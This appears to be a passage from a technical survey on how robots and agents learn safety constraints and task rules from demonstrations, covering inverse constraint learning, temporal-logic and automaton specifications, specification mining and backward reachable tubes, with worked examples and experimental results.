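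Seeing different people avoid the lawn also makes it less plausible that they all simply dislike grass. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 10% chance to the lawn being forbidden, and a 10% chance to each person disliking grass enough never to cross it. After watching one person avoid the lawn, the robot considers a rule and a dislike about equally likely. After it watches five people avoid the lawn, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 in favour of a rule, if their tastes are independent. But if there is a 1% chance that everybody in the area dislikes grass, the odds can't rise above about 11 to 1, however many people the robot watches.

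Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a natural way to use such data, learning one penalty that all the demonstrators share, can fail for soft constraints, even when the learner knows the rewards.

Suppose the rule lets each person cross the lawn on one day in five. Crossing saves two steps, worth 2 to a stroller and 6 to a courier in a hurry. Both cross as often as the rule allows. A penalty can explain the stroller's behaviour only if it is exactly 2, because with a smaller one it would be best to cross every day, and with a larger one it would be best never to cross. For the courier, the penalty has to be exactly 6, so no shared penalty fits both. And with a penalty of 2, both routes are equally good for the stroller, so breaking the rule by crossing every day would be just as good as crossing one day in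 five. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some cases every reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour also makes some unsafe policy optimal.

### A game over many tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, learn a shared cost with a separate multiplier for each task, which avoids the problem of a shared penalty. In the garden, crossing the lawn would have a cost of 1 for everyone, with a multiplier of 2 for the stroller and 6 for the courier. Their learner must be given the reward for each task, so it doesn't handle unknown goals, but it shows how much a variety of tasks can help.

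They describe learning as a game between a constraint player and one policy player for each of K tasks:

max over c, min over π₁…π_K, max over λ₁…λ_K > 0 of Σ [J(πᵢᴱ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)]

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and πᵢᴱ is the demonstrator's policy in task i. In each round, the learner first trains one policy per task to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. Then, from the constraints that all the demonstrators satisfy, it picks the one that these policies violate most.

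Kim and colleagues warn that when this game has only one task, the learner tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, as the single-task likelihood methods do. Adding more tasks helps because the learner can't forbid any behaviour that one of the demonstrators needed.

Recovering the true constraint exactly takes many different demonstrator policies. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible when there are as many policies as state-action pairs, provided that each policy is optimal, is limited by the constraint, and is not a mixture of the others. A grid with 100 cells and four moves would require 400 such policies.

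They therefore aim for good behaviour on new tasks instead. The guarantee assumes that the tasks come independently from one distribution, that the true constraint is among the candidates, and that the demonstrators are safe, though not necessarily optimal. If the learner has seen enough tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ, some constraint found during the game meets two conditions on average over new tasks of T steps:

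- The agent earns at most 2εT less reward than the demonstrator would.
- The agent's true cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T, where ε̄ is an error that shrinks as the game goes on.

The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it can still be large. With 1,000 candidates and δ = ε = 0.05, the first condition alone requires about 2,100 tasks, according to the calculation in the proof. That limits the loss to 0.1 per step, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. Both conditions concern averages, so the agent may still behave unsafely in a particular task.

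The experiments needed far fewer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to one of ten goals in the rightmost column. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost. Kim and colleagues divided the maze into 100 cells, 64 of them open, and showed which cells the learned constraints marked as walls.

| Training data | Open cells wrongly marked as walls |
|---|---|
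| One task | 15 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, keeping the highest score for each cell | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 |

The single-task constraint blocked seven of the ten goals. Averaging the separate constraints didn't help much, probably because most demonstrators had no reason to visit any goal but their own, so most of the constraints marked each goal as a wall. When the learner trained on all ten tasks together, one demonstrator's visit was enough to keep a cell open.

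Kim and colleagues also tested single tasks with a speed limit or a straight boundary. When they told the learner the form of the constraint, it found the correct value. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner no longer found the exact constraint, but its policy still got more reward than the demonstrator and was about as safe.

### Safe mixtures without known rewards

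Lindner and colleagues don't use the rewards. They describe each policy by its expected features, which are the average discounted totals of quantities such as speed or time spent in a certain place. They assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, but the learner doesn't know the weights, thresholds or number of constraints.

If two policies are safe, so is any mixture of them. Let J(π) be a policy's expected cost and ξ the threshold. A mixture that gives policy π₁ a share λ and policy π₂ the rest has an expected cost of:

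λ J(π₁) + (1 − λ) J(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ

Suppose the robot watches a resident and a postman who both obey the garden's rules, and records how often they use each route.

| | Lawn | Path | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Postman | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Equal mixture | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The rules might limit lawn crossings to 20%, or limit wear on the path to 80%, or limit some weighted sum of the two. If both people satisfy the limits, whatever they are, the mixture does too. The robot doesn't need to know why either person chose those routes, or whether they chose well.

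With more demonstrators, the safe set consists of every policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs. This set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Each flat side of the hull is a linear constraint, so the learner can give these constraints, along with the reward for a new task, to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

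The drawback is that the learner treats everything outside the hull as unsafe. The robot can't take the path every day, because neither the resident nor the postman did, and the rules might limit wear on the path to 80%. It also can't combine the resident's 20% on the lawn with the postman's 60% on the road. If a third person took the path every day, the hull would grow from a line to a triangle, and the robot could take the path every day too.

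Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the learner can't do better than the best demonstrator, because such a sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull, and each corner is a demonstrator's behaviour. In the garden, a robot trying to save steps would copy the resident and get an average reward of −5.6.

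The hull eventually contains the best safe policy if the demonstrators are optimal and new rewards come from the same distribution as theirs. Each demonstrator's behaviour is then at a corner of the true safe set, and every corner that matters is demonstrated at some point. But with 20 constraints and 10 features, there can be on the order of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, corners. The theorem is of little practical use for demonstrators who make maximum-entropy mistakes. With β = 1, 10 features and a discount factor of 0.9, its guarantee requires more than 10⁴⁴ demonstrations.

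In a simulation of drivers at a four-way intersection, about 200 demonstrations were enough. All the policies the method found inside its safe set were safe, and with enough demonstrations they also earned high rewards. Sometimes, especially when the set was small, the optimiser found no policy inside it, and the car stopped before the intersection and earned no reward.

Lindner and colleagues compared their convex method with inverse reinforcement learning, which often produced unsafe driving policies. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the cars usually avoided them, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances. When the inverse reinforcement learner had seen only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on, it violated the constraints much more often, probably because the learned penalties were the wrong size for the new reward. The convex method remained safe in this test.

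### Learning the goal where no rule applies

A single demonstration can reveal the goal if the constraint affects only part of it. A person who walks in a straight line until they reach a flower bed, then goes round it, shows a wish to save steps before the bed comes into play. Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, use this idea to learn the reward first and the constraint afterwards:

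1. The learner divides each demonstration into overlapping stretches of three points and estimates the reward separately for each.
2. Most estimates should agree. The learner treats the outliers as places where an unknown constraint was affecting the motion, and sets them aside.
3. It fits one reward to the remaining stretches.
4. With this reward, it uses the KKT conditions to find the obstacles that explain the rest of the motion.

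In eight simulated scenes, the learned reward was almost exactly right, and the learned obstacles had an average overlap of 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Chaubey and colleagues also tried slightly wrong rewards. The reward had four weights on the robot's state that summed to 1. Raising one weight by 0.01 and lowering another by the same amount reduced the average overlap to 0.49, and the opposite change reduced it to 0.24. A designer who guesses the reward is unlikely to get the weights that close.

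However, the method requires the system's equations of motion, a reward of a known quadratic form and box-shaped obstacles. It must also detect the outliers correctly, which partly failed on one demonstration with a real robot arm. If the constraint affects the whole demonstration, as a dislike of grass or a ban on it would in a field that is all grass, the method has no unaffected stretch to learn from.

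Liu and colleagues describe reward decomposition, a 2023 method by Jang and colleagues that learns one overall reward from the demonstrations and splits it into a task part and a remainder. The task part can use only features that the designer has listed as relevant to the task, and the learner makes this part account for as much of the behaviour as possible. The remainder represents the constraint, which the agent can carry over to new tasks.

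In the garden, the designer might list only the number of steps. The remainder would then be a penalty on the lawn, which the learner would treat as a constraint even if the person just disliked grass. Whether something counts as a goal or a constraint therefore depends on the designer's list.

### Mixed demonstrators

The methods that learn from several tasks assume that all the demonstrators follow the same rule. If residents may cross the lawn and visitors may not, a learner that pools their walks and looks for a hard constraint will conclude that everyone may cross.

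Liu and colleagues describe a method by Qiao and colleagues (2023) for recordings that don't label which type of demonstrator produced each trajectory. The method estimates how likely each type is to visit each state and take each action, then assigns every trajectory to the type that fits it best. It learns a separate constraint for each type and trains a policy for each, with extra reward for behaviour that is recognisable as that type's. It uses the new policies to help refine the estimates, then repeats the process.

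This works best when differences in behaviour come from differences in the rules. Two visitors who must both keep off the lawn will still visit different places if they are going to different houses, so the method might put them in separate groups and learn each group's constraint from only part of the evidence.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes the opposite, that demonstrators differ in their preferences but share one hard constraint. Its method, MOCI, also starts with unlabelled trajectories. It alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory came from each type of demonstrator and updating each type's reward to fit the trajectories it probably produced. It adds forbidden states by a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's, but evaluates each candidate state using the trajectories of all the types together.

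In the test, one type of demonstrator preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. The learner received ten trajectories from each type, shuffled together. On a 5-by-5 grid, the constraint it learned had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a greedy likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural maximum-entropy method. If every cell is marked as either allowed or forbidden, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25.

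Separating the two types contributed little to this result. Over 50 runs, MOCI had an average error of 0.023 with two types and 0.027 when it treated everyone as one type, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Most of its advantage over the other methods must have come from something else, perhaps learning the reward instead of relying on a fixed one.

MOCI also must be given the number of types, and it wrongly forbade some ordinary cells that neither type had visited. The test also did not show that MOCI can tell a dislike from a rule. MOCI learned a negative reward weight for water for both types and also prohibited water, so it accounted for their avoidance of water twice. The paper warns that if the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, MOCI will forbid a cell that the demonstrators merely disliked.

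## How are rules about order and timing learned?

A rule such as "wipe your feet before you go in" restricts the order of actions. A visitor may be on the path or in the hall, and breaks the rule only by going from the path to the hall without using the mat. The methods described so far judge each state and action separately, so they can't learn this rule from an ordinary description of the state.

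Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a yellow tile to recharge and avoid red tiles, which are lava. Blue tiles are water, and a robot that gets wet must dry itself on a brown tile before it recharges. A robot that visits water, then a drying tile, then a recharge tile follows this rule, but one that visits the same three tiles and recharges before drying breaks it. No list of forbidden tiles can distinguish these two trajectories, so the learner needs a specification, which describes what makes a whole trajectory correct.

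### One rule in three forms

In words, the rule is that a robot that has been in water may recharge only if it has dried off since. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, makes such sentences precise by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. In one version of this logic, the rule becomes:

H((recharge ∧ P water) ⇒ (¬water S drying))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". H means "at every step so far", P means "at least once so far" and S means "since". The formula requires that whenever the robot is on a recharge tile after having been in water, it has stood on a drying tile since it was last in water. Other versions of the logic look forward, with G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until".

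A deterministic finite automaton can check the same rule. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, give the standard definition. The automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, an alphabet of symbols it can read, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. These states serve as memory and are separate from the robot's position on the grid. Three are enough for the drying rule:

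| Current state | After water | After a drying tile | After a recharge tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Wet | Dry | Dry |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

"Dry" and "wet" are accepting states. The sequence water, drying, recharge takes the automaton from dry to wet and back to dry, where it stays during the recharge. The sequence water, recharge, drying takes it to wet and then to broken, which it can't leave.

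If the learner knew that wetness mattered, it could add these labels to the robot's state and treat "broken" as an ordinary forbidden state, but it doesn't know what to remember. Remembering everything is impractical, since with five kinds of tile there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible records of 15 steps.

Specifications are also easier to combine than rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward for the simpler task of recharging while avoiding lava, and an agent that maximised it behaved correctly on the original map. When they removed one recharge tile, the same reward led the agent into the lava. Two specifications can be joined with "and", and a trajectory that satisfies the combined specification satisfies both on any map.

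### Scoring against random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learn a specification by comparing how often the demonstrator satisfies it with how often an agent acting at random would. If the two rates are the same, the specification explains nothing about the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator always satisfies a specification that random actions rarely satisfy, the demonstrator was probably trying to satisfy it.

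Let p be the demonstrator's rate and q the random one. The maximum-entropy model starts from random behaviour, multiplies the probability of every trajectory that satisfies the specification by p/q, and multiplies the probability of every other trajectory by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The learner estimates p as the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy the specification. The score is the amount by which the log-likelihood of the demonstrations exceeds its value under random behaviour:

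n [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in brackets is the KL divergence between the two rates. It is also large when the demonstrator satisfies a specification much less often than expected by chance, so the learner rejects any specification for which p is below q.

Suppose there are five demonstrations, with these invented random rates:

| Specification | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random rate | Score |
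|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is correct | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 5 | 10% | 11.5 |
| Avoid lava and recharge, but never while wet | 5 | 4% | 16.1 |
| Avoid lava and recharge, and never touch water | 3 | 3% | 7.2 |

If the second and third specifications were equally probable beforehand, the third is now about 98 times as probable as the second. The ban on water is even stricter, but two demonstrations break it, so it scores lower. Its score is still positive because this method tolerates some violations.

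When one specification is stricter than another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one scores at least as high, because random actions satisfy it no more often. This is the size principle again, with the random rate as the measure of size. The algorithm uses this to avoid calculating some random rates, since calculating one exactly is #P-complete, and no efficient method is known for such counting problems. It works from the strictest candidates to the loosest and skips any candidate satisfied by no more demonstrations than a stricter one just before it.

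In the test, the robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and it received five demonstrations that also followed the drying rule. It chose among 930 formulas, including absurd ones such as "get wet before entering lava". The algorithm calculated 172 random rates in about 95 seconds and returned the drying rule exactly. This result depended heavily on limiting the candidates to those 930 formulas. With no restriction, the specification that permits only the demonstrated trajectories would score best.

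### Bayesian inference over formulas

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) considers only formulas built from three kinds of clause: something must always hold, a step must eventually happen, or one step must come before another. One of its priors arranges the steps in separate chains, with a fixed order within each chain and none between chains. Another arranges them in trees, where each step must come before everything that branches from it, and favours longer sequences.

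Shah and colleagues don't use a model of the environment, which they would need to calculate how often random behaviour satisfies a formula. Instead, they assume that each clause would hold half the time by chance. An extra clause therefore doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, so ten such demonstrations favour the stricter formula by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A demonstration that breaks the formula gets a very small but nonzero likelihood. When they tried a likelihood without the doubling, the learner gave more weight to simple formulas that captured little of the task.

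They tested the method on 71 demonstrations in which six people set a dinner table, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. The true specification had three parts:

- Wrists had to stay clear of a centrepiece.
- Every piece that the meal required had to end up in its place.
- The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl.

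With the first prior, the true formula was always among the learner's five most probable candidates. With the second, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required people to place the fork before the spoon. Only four of the demonstrations broke this supposed rule.

The fork-first order was apparently a habit, but the learner accepted it as a rule despite the exceptions. A learner that tolerated no exceptions would have rejected it, but would also reject a true rule the first time a demonstrator made a mistake. Accepting the false rule does little harm here, since a robot that places the fork first still sets the table correctly. It would matter more if the forks arrived late, because the robot would wait for them when it could be placing a spoon.

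The method can also learn from behaviour labelled as incorrect. An expert judged whether pilots had achieved each of three objectives in 24 simulated air-combat exercises. Shah and colleagues trained the method on 18 exercises at a time and tested it on the other six. Its predictions scored between 0.67 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The learned formulas still included conditions that merely tended to accompany success. For example, the formula for losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft also required the pilots to shoot down three-quarters of the enemy's.

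### Detours that reveal an order

Suppose the doormat in the garden lies at the end of the path, right in front of the door. The person steps on it every day, but would do so even without a rule about wiping feet. If the mat instead lies two steps to one side, and the person goes there every time before going in, the robot can infer that the detour has a purpose.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply this reasoning to robots that move through continuous space. Their learner receives only correct demonstrations, from a demonstrator who comes within a known fraction of the best possible result. It learns the structure of the formula and uses the KKT conditions to find the boundaries of the regions that the formula refers to. It works as follows:

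1. Find the shortest formula that every demonstration satisfies and that every known incorrect trajectory breaks. At first there are no incorrect trajectories.
2. Look for a trajectory that satisfies this formula and earns clearly more reward than the demonstrator did.
3. If there is one, the formula must be missing something. Add the trajectory to the incorrect ones and return to the first step. If there isn't, stop.

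The invented trajectories serve the same purpose as the better trajectories in the elimination methods. Without them, the learner could choose a formula that every trajectory satisfies.

In one test, a robot had to go to a mug, then to a coffee machine, then to a goal. From a demonstration in one room, the learner worked out that the mug had to come before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine had to come before the goal, because the best route reached the coffee machine before the goal anyway. In a second room, visiting the goal first would have been shorter, but the demonstrator still went to the coffee machine first. With both demonstrations, the learner found the full rule.

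Chou and colleagues also taught a robot arm to prepare a drink, using two human demonstrations in virtual reality. The arm had to press a button on a tap, pick up a cup and take it to a customer without tipping it. The learner's first two formulas allowed the arm to press the button and pick up the cup in either order, and the third was correct. Each formula took about 30 minutes to compute. Both demonstrations also passed through an area where the robot could hand over the cup, but the learner left this area out of the formula because passing through it took no extra effort. For the same reason, the learner could miss a real requirement to visit a place that happened to be on the way.

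Chou and colleagues prove that the procedure finds a formula that explains the demonstrations, if one exists in their language and the planner never misses a better trajectory. The planner they used for complicated robots can miss better trajectories, so the guarantee doesn't apply when that planner is used.

These formulas can also include time limits. For example, F[0,8] p requires the robot to reach region p within eight steps. In the coffee and drink tests, however, the time window covered the whole demonstration, so the learner inferred the order of the steps but no deadlines. Deadlines raise the same problem as the porter's load, since someone who always finishes in six steps may have no deadline.

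### Why the search for an automaton is hard

A learner that considers every possible automaton must choose from infinitely many. With four kinds of tile, there are 1,024 possible automata with two states, about 4 million with three and nearly 69 billion with four, if copies that differ only in how the states are numbered count separately. The learner also doesn't know how many states the automaton needs, because that depends on what the rule requires an agent to remember. Each transition leads either to one state or to another, so the learner can't follow a gradient to improve its guess in small steps, as it could when training a neural network.

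Labelled examples don't make the search easy either. Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton that accepts a given set of correct sequences and rejects a set of incorrect ones, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that even finding one whose size is guaranteed to be within any fixed power of the smallest one's size is NP-hard. If all the examples are correct sequences, the smallest automaton is easy to find but useless, because it has a single state and accepts everything.

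Baert and colleagues avoid the search by deciding in advance what the automaton's states record. Their method finds situations that recur across demonstrations and treats them as sub-goals. It then makes a single pass through the data, creating one state for each set of completed sub-goals it observes. Suppose people build a tower with a red and a yellow block at the base and a green one on top. Some start with red and others with yellow, but both orders lead to the state "red and yellow done", and green comes next. The automaton also records how often people chose each order. However, the method counts each sub-goal only once per demonstration, so it can't represent a robot that dries off and then gets wet again.

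### Inventing the labelled examples

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) keeps the full range of automata and has the learner guess the missing labels. In the paper's example, a robot slips into the water, then detours to a drying tile before heading for a recharge tile. If the learner's current guess is "avoid lava and recharge", the detour is surprising because a direct route was open. The learner therefore labels the direct route as incorrect and looks for a small automaton that rejects it. One of the simplest requires the robot to visit a drying tile between water and recharging.

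The search repeats these steps:

1. A solver lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labels so far, and the learner picks one at random, favouring the smaller ones.
2. A planner works out how a maximum-entropy agent would behave if this automaton described its task. The surprise of a demonstration is minus the logarithm of its probability under that behaviour.
3. For each point where the agent could have left the demonstrated trajectory, the learner calculates how the surprise would change if leaving there were slightly more or less valuable.
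4. It picks a trajectory that leaves at an influential point and reverses its label. If the automaton accepts an attractive alternative that the demonstrator passed up, the learner labels that alternative as incorrect. If the demonstrator took a risk that looks too dangerous under the automaton, the learner labels one of the possible outcomes as correct.

In the third step, the learner uses a gradient to choose the next label. Automata can't change gradually, so the learner calculates the gradient with respect to the value of leaving a trajectory at a given point, which is an ordinary number.

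Each automaton's score is its description length plus the surprise, and lower is better. If a new automaton raises the probability of the detour from 5% to 50%, the surprise falls from 3.0 to 0.7, so the new automaton scores better if it adds less than 2.3 to the description length. The learner sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck, and regularly goes back to one of the best it has found.

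In one experiment, the learner started with one unfinished demonstration and the rules that the robot had to recharge and avoid lava. Within five rounds, it found a good automaton that included the drying rule. In another, it started with two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge, and it learned both the drying rule and the ban on lava. A search that went through the automata in order of size did worse in both experiments.

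The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly on sequences that the map and a 15-step limit made impossible to tell apart. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that demonstrations in general have this limit, since nobody can learn to avoid a type of tile from a map that has none. They also merged repeated tiles of the same colour into one to simplify the problem, so the learner couldn't have found a rule such as "stay on the drying tile for two steps".

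### Essential and optional steps

Software agents rarely do a task the same way twice. An agent that opens a code editor and searches for text may or may not see a loading screen, and the run is correct either way. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) use two to ten correct runs to work out which steps are essential.

The method first merges the runs into one graph, where each state is a screenshot. It compares screenshots by visual similarity and, in unclear cases, uses a language model to determine whether the differences matter. It then applies dominator analysis, a technique from compiler design. A state d dominates a state s if every path from the start to s passes through d. For example, the editor's main window is essential because every run passes through it to reach the search results, while the loading screen is optional because some runs reach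 the results without it. A new run passes if it includes all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right place, even if it also includes other states.

After training on three runs, the method correctly classified all 25 new runs as successes or failures, of which 14 were failures. The agent's own reports were 82% accurate. The failures may have been easy to spot, because the researchers simulated most of them by removing the software extension under test. The method was less good at identifying causes, recognising 8 of the 11 failures due to the product but only 1 of the 3 due to the agent.

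Three runs are also a small sample for deciding what is essential. An optional screen that appears 80% of the time has a 51% chance of appearing in all three, and the method would then require it. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%.

Dominator analysis finds only the steps that every run needs, so it misses many rules. It can't learn prohibitions because it always accepts extra steps, and it would pass an agent that deleted a file on its way to the search results. It would also miss the drying rule. Because some robots never get wet and go straight to the recharge tile, the method would treat the drying tile as optional even for robots that are wet. Sharma and colleagues add that the method doesn't model timing.

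### Learning from failures

Except in the air-combat test, all the learners above received only examples of correct behaviour. In software engineering, where the task is called specification mining, many tools also need negative traces, which are records of runs that went wrong. These are often easy to get from software, but Chou and colleagues note that with robots it can be unsafe to ask a demonstrator to spill the drink or hit an obstacle.

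*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs both correct and incorrect traces. Most earlier tools describe each event as true or false, but this one also handles numbers. It first looks for functions that explain how each variable changes, such as adding 1 to a coordinate. It then rewrites the traces using these functions and comparisons such as "the player is where the hole is". Finally, it searches for the shortest goal and the shortest safety rule that hold in the correct traces and fail in the incorrect ones.

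In one example, a player crosses a frozen lake with three holes. From two successful and two failed games, the method learned the right goal but the wrong safety rule, "never move up", which happened to separate the successes from the failures. A program that followed this rule walked down into a hole. With that failure added to the data, the method learned to avoid two of the holes, but the program fell into the third. With one more failure added, the method learned to avoid all three.

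The programs that the mining method learned from 12 successes and 12 failures won on all 50 test boards, including boards with the holes in new places. The best imitation methods won on 42 after learning from 1,000 successful games. They saw no failures, but the researchers told them which actions were available, while the mining method had to work that out.

In a second game, the player had to walk round a cliff. Kouteili and colleagues trained the method on a single board where the cliff was one row high, and the rule it learned kept the player out of that row between the start and the goal. On boards with cliffs up to three rows high, the program won 17 of 50 games. When it was trained on boards that varied in the same way, it won all 50.

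## What does a learned constraint describe, and does it carry over to new settings?

A designer usually wants a learned constraint so that an agent can use it for a new task or in a different machine. How well it carries over depends on what the learner inferred.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 10 m/s. A car moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so this one needs 10 m if it can brake at 5 m/s² and 5 m if it can brake at 10 m/s². At 8 m from the wall, the car with weaker brakes hasn't hit anything yet, but even braking fully it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A careful driver of that car therefore never drives at 10 m/s within 10 m of the wall.

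The driver's rule is only "don't hit the wall". Control theorists call the states that break such a rule the failure set. The inevitable-failure set, which they call a backward reachable tube, also includes every state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can't tell the two sets apart from demonstrations, and that an ideal learner recovers the larger one. Unlike the rule, this larger set depends on how well the demonstrator's car brakes.

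### Why demonstrations can't separate the two sets

Suppose two drivers have identical cars and the same reward, but one has a rule to avoid the failure set and the other has a rule to avoid the inevitable-failure set, which includes the failure set. The second driver therefore obeys the first driver's rule. The first driver also obeys the second's, because entering the inevitable-failure set would lead to a crash. Both rules allow the same policies, so the drivers have the same best policies, and no number of demonstrations will show which rule a driver is following.

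The same reasoning applies to any rule between the two. A ban on driving at 10 m/s when 7 m from the wall would restrict a driver with strong brakes, who could stop in time from there, but not a driver with weak brakes, who already stays further away at that speed.

Which of these rules the learner picks depends on its method. Qadri and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the method that trains a policy, compares it with the demonstrations and corrects the constraint:

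1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a maximum-entropy policy. This policy has some chance of visiting every state, including those from which a crash is inevitable.
2. The demonstrator is a maximum-entropy agent that obeys the true constraint. It has some chance of visiting every state outside the inevitable-failure set, and none of visiting a state inside it.
3. The learner trains a classifier to tell the two agents' states apart. The best possible classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the learner's visits divided by the demonstrator's. The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes, which is exactly the inevitable-failure set.

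The proof that one round is enough assumes perfect training and a demonstrator that covers every safe state. With a limited number of demonstrations, safe states that no demonstration visited would also get an infinite score. Demonstrations of several tasks make this less likely.

The problem doesn't arise in the garden example because a person can stop instantly at the edge of the lawn, which makes the two sets the same. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested constraint learning on similarly agile systems, which gave the impression that learners recover the true rule.

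### Two simulated cars

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid a round obstacle in a changeable wind. Failure counted as inevitable if no way of driving was guaranteed to avoid the obstacle in the worst possible wind. Both cars cruised at a speed of 0.6. The more agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. Both limits were 0.7 for the other car.

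An agile car facing the obstacle can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest wind, which blows at about 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the wind can push it into the obstacle.

The learner used the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues with about 200 start and goal pairs. Separately, the researchers calculated the true inevitable-failure sets with a numerical solver on a grid of 8 million states. The less agile car had the larger set, and for both cars the learned constraint resembled the calculated set. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to parts of the map that the demonstrations hardly covered. The experiment covered only one simple system with one obstacle, but the theory predicts the same result for any system with momentum.

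The larger set is more useful for some purposes. Calculating it is normally hard and requires the failure set as an input, but a constraint learner can estimate it from safe behaviour alone. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses such an estimate to train a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous actions. In four simulated tasks, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. The method assumes that the demonstrator follows a known controller except when avoiding danger. If the demonstrator departs from that controller for other reasons, the learner marks some safe states as forbidden, and the filter becomes too cautious.

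### Moving the constraint to another machine

The inevitable-failure set is tied to the machine that produced the demonstrations. The table shows what happens when the two cars exchange learned constraints.

| Demonstrator's brakes | New car's brakes | Learned minimum distance at 10 m/s | Distance the new car needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 10 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m |

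In the first row, the constraint is too cautious because it makes the new car start slowing down 5 m earlier than necessary. If the car begins a task at 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, it has already broken the learned constraint, so a planner will find no permitted plan, even though the car could stop in time.

In the second row, the constraint is too lax for a car that only checks whether its present state is allowed. At 10 m/s and 6 m from the wall, the car passes this check, then hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. The smaller forbidden set does no harm if the car plans ahead and accounts for its own brakes, because it will find that every plan from 6 m leads into that set and will start to brake at 10 m.

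Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for constraints learned from a demonstrator agile enough to avoid failure at the last moment. They add that a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine would make a less agile one too cautious. However, this doesn't follow from their definitions, under which the less agile machine's inevitable-failure set contains the more agile machine's. Whenever the less agile machine is safe, it has a plan that avoids failure forever. That plan never takes it into its own inevitable-failure set, so it can't take it into the smaller learned set either. A designer with a choice of demonstrators should therefore prefer the most agile one, provided the new machine plans ahead.

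Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the two cars, this gives a distance of 5 m at 10 m/s, which is no better than learning from the car with strong brakes alone. A car would have to brake at 50 m/s² to bring the distance down to 1 m. The method helps more when the machines have different strengths, for example if one brakes well and another swerves well.

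Researchers who learn rewards also use demonstrations from varied dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with fewer demonstrations. The learner first collects demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, then under whichever would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

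Another option is to describe states by features that don't depend on the machine. If the constraint can refer only to the car's position, and some demonstrators drive slowly right up to the wall, the learner can forbid only the wall.

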